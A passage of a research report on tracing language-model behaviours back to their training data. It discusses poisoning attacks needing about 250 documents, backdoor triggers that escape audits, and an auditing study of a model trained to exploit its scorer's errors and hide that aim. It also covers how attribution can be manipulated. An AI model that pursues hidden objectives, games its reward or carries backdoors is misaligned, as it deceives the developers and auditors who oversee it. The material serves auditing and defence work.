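Outside researchers can rarely do the same. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because it was the only recent, competitive open model family whose developers had released the post-training data and checkpoints they needed. Blank and colleagues could study only the OLMo and Tülu models for a similar reason. The published evidence that attribution works on real training data therefore comes from very few models, all much smaller than the most capable commercial systems.

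An auditing exercise suggests how valuable access to a model's weights and training data can be. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scores its responses, and to conceal that aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim tried to discover it. The three with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams searched the text of the training data and examined the model's internal activations, but did not use an information score. The exercise favoured text search because the training data included documents that described the errors.

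Reinforcement learning creates another problem, because the model generates much of its own training data and the developer has to save it. In Nautiyal's experiment, the training logs contained only short codes computed from the responses, so the test of individual responses had to use newly generated ones instead of the ones the model had been trained on.

### When a search finds nothing suspicious

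An attribution method starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. If a backdoor has a secret trigger, normal queries won't activate it, and attributing the model's responses to those queries may return only normal data. A clean result means only that the method found no suspicious training examples for the chosen queries, and other queries could still reveal problems.

Xiao and Aranguri partly overcame this limitation. They took random prompts from real users and random preference pairs, calculated how similar each change in the model's responses was to each pair, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to accept, along with the pairs that had taught it to accept them. They found the problem in OLMo 2 this way, without knowing what to look for. But a person still had to interpret the groups, and a trigger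 that real users never type would not have appeared among the prompts.

#### A few hundred poisoned documents

The number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor may not grow with the size of the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 documents were enough to make language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger. For the largest model, these documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. The stamped images in Tailor and colleagues' backdoor test made up 1% of the training set, a share about 6,000 times as large.

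The absolute numbers are more similar, at 250 documents for one trigger and 50 images for each pattern. But near-perfect retrieval of the images may not carry over to the documents, because at the same error rate a larger search produces more false matches. Suppose one harmless document in 10,000 scores as highly as the poisoned ones. In a corpus of 365 million documents, the size that Chang and colleagues indexed, an auditor would find about 36,500 harmless documents mixed with the 250 poisoned ones. In a pool of 5,000 images, the same error rate would produce about one false match in every two searches.

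Redundancy is another problem for information loss. If 250 documents have the same features as the query, and the prior variance and observation noise are both 1, removing one document loses 0.002 nats, while removing all 250 loses 2.76. A greedy search may therefore never start removing the group, so information gain is again the better choice.

Once the auditor knows the trigger, a keyword search may be enough to find the poisoned documents if they contain the same unusual string. Discovering the trigger is harder, and the auditor can't do it from attribution scores alone.

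#### Many weak contributions

Some behaviours may have no small set of responsible examples. In the study by Blank and colleagues, the rate at which OLMo 3 7B gave in to users' objections rose from 12% to 32% after DPO. Only 4% of the training examples were multi-turn conversations. Among these, a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. On average, the preferred responses did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones.

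The behaviour appears to have come from the models that wrote the responses. For much of the dataset, a large model wrote every preferred response and a small model wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to users' objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 further models on responses from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between each pair's rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

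They then applied Xiao and Aranguri's activation method, which had worked well on OLMo 2. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs, almost a quarter of the dataset, did not solve the problem. In a separate test, about 75,000 random pairs produced the full effect, so a developer could remove more than 70% of the data at random and leave the behaviour unchanged. These results fit the explanation that the cause is spread thinly across the dataset, though they don't rule out a better ranking.

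The surrogate shows why a ranking fails in such a case. Suppose 100,000 training examples have the query's features and the label 1, again with a prior variance and noise variance of 1. Each has an information loss of 0.000005 nats, so no example stands out. Removing 60,000 of them gives an information loss of 0.46 nats and increases the standard deviation by 58%, but the prediction stays within 0.0001 of 1. Information loss correctly measures the information the group supplied, but deleting the group would not change the model's answer.

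It makes more sense to attribute such behaviours to sources than to single examples. A developer could compare the groups of pairs written by different models, as Xiao and Aranguri did. The definition of information loss already applies to a group of any size, but the score would still need a separate measure of direction.

#### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who supplies training data or trains the model may have a reason to hide what caused a behaviour. Information scores depend on the other data and on the trained features, so anyone who controls either can influence which examples receive credit. Other attribution methods also depend on both to some extent. An auditor can make deception harder by comparing methods that use different evidence, keeping independent records of where the data came from, and retraining without the suspected examples.

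### What looking inside the network can show

Researchers who study a network's internal activations can often work without the training data. A common approach is to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a behaviour, then add or remove it while the model runs. Xiao and Aranguri took the direction they had used to rank the preference pairs and added it to the activations of the OLMo 2 model from before DPO, which almost never complied with harmful requests. When they added it strongly enough, the model complied with 29% of harmful requests that included a harmless instruction, but there was little effect on harmful requests without one.

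This experiment shows, without retraining, that the direction can produce the behaviour inside the network. It doesn't show how the model learned the behaviour during training, so a developer who wants to correct the dataset still needs to connect the direction to training examples. A list of training examples is of little help in monitoring or changing the internal process that produces a response in a model already in use, because the list doesn't identify that process.

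Kowal and colleagues combine the two approaches. They replace the model's output in the usual influence formula with the strength of a chosen internal direction, such as one associated with malicious responses. For the response about revenge, this method identified training data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. They also fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data in four areas, including medical advice and computer code. Removing the examples their method ranked highest reduced malicious behaviour more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

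A simpler method skips the gradients and scores each example by how strongly it activates the direction. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. On real conversations written by volunteers, a model trained on the 5% of examples this method ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data. It scored 0.8 out of 100 for malicious behaviour, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on all the data and 0.5 for the model before fine-tuning, so the differences were small. The method was less reliable when the training data didn't resemble the behaviour. For example, it sometimes failed to identify the mistakes in mathematics problems that had made a model malicious.

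Information scores could also be applied to internal directions, because the latent quantity in the surrogate can be any output that has a gradient, including the strength of a direction. The score would then measure which examples made the model's use of that direction more certain, which might reduce matches on irrelevant wording. It would still not show whether an example strengthened or weakened the direction. Neither Tailor and colleagues nor Kowal and colleagues test information scores on internal directions.
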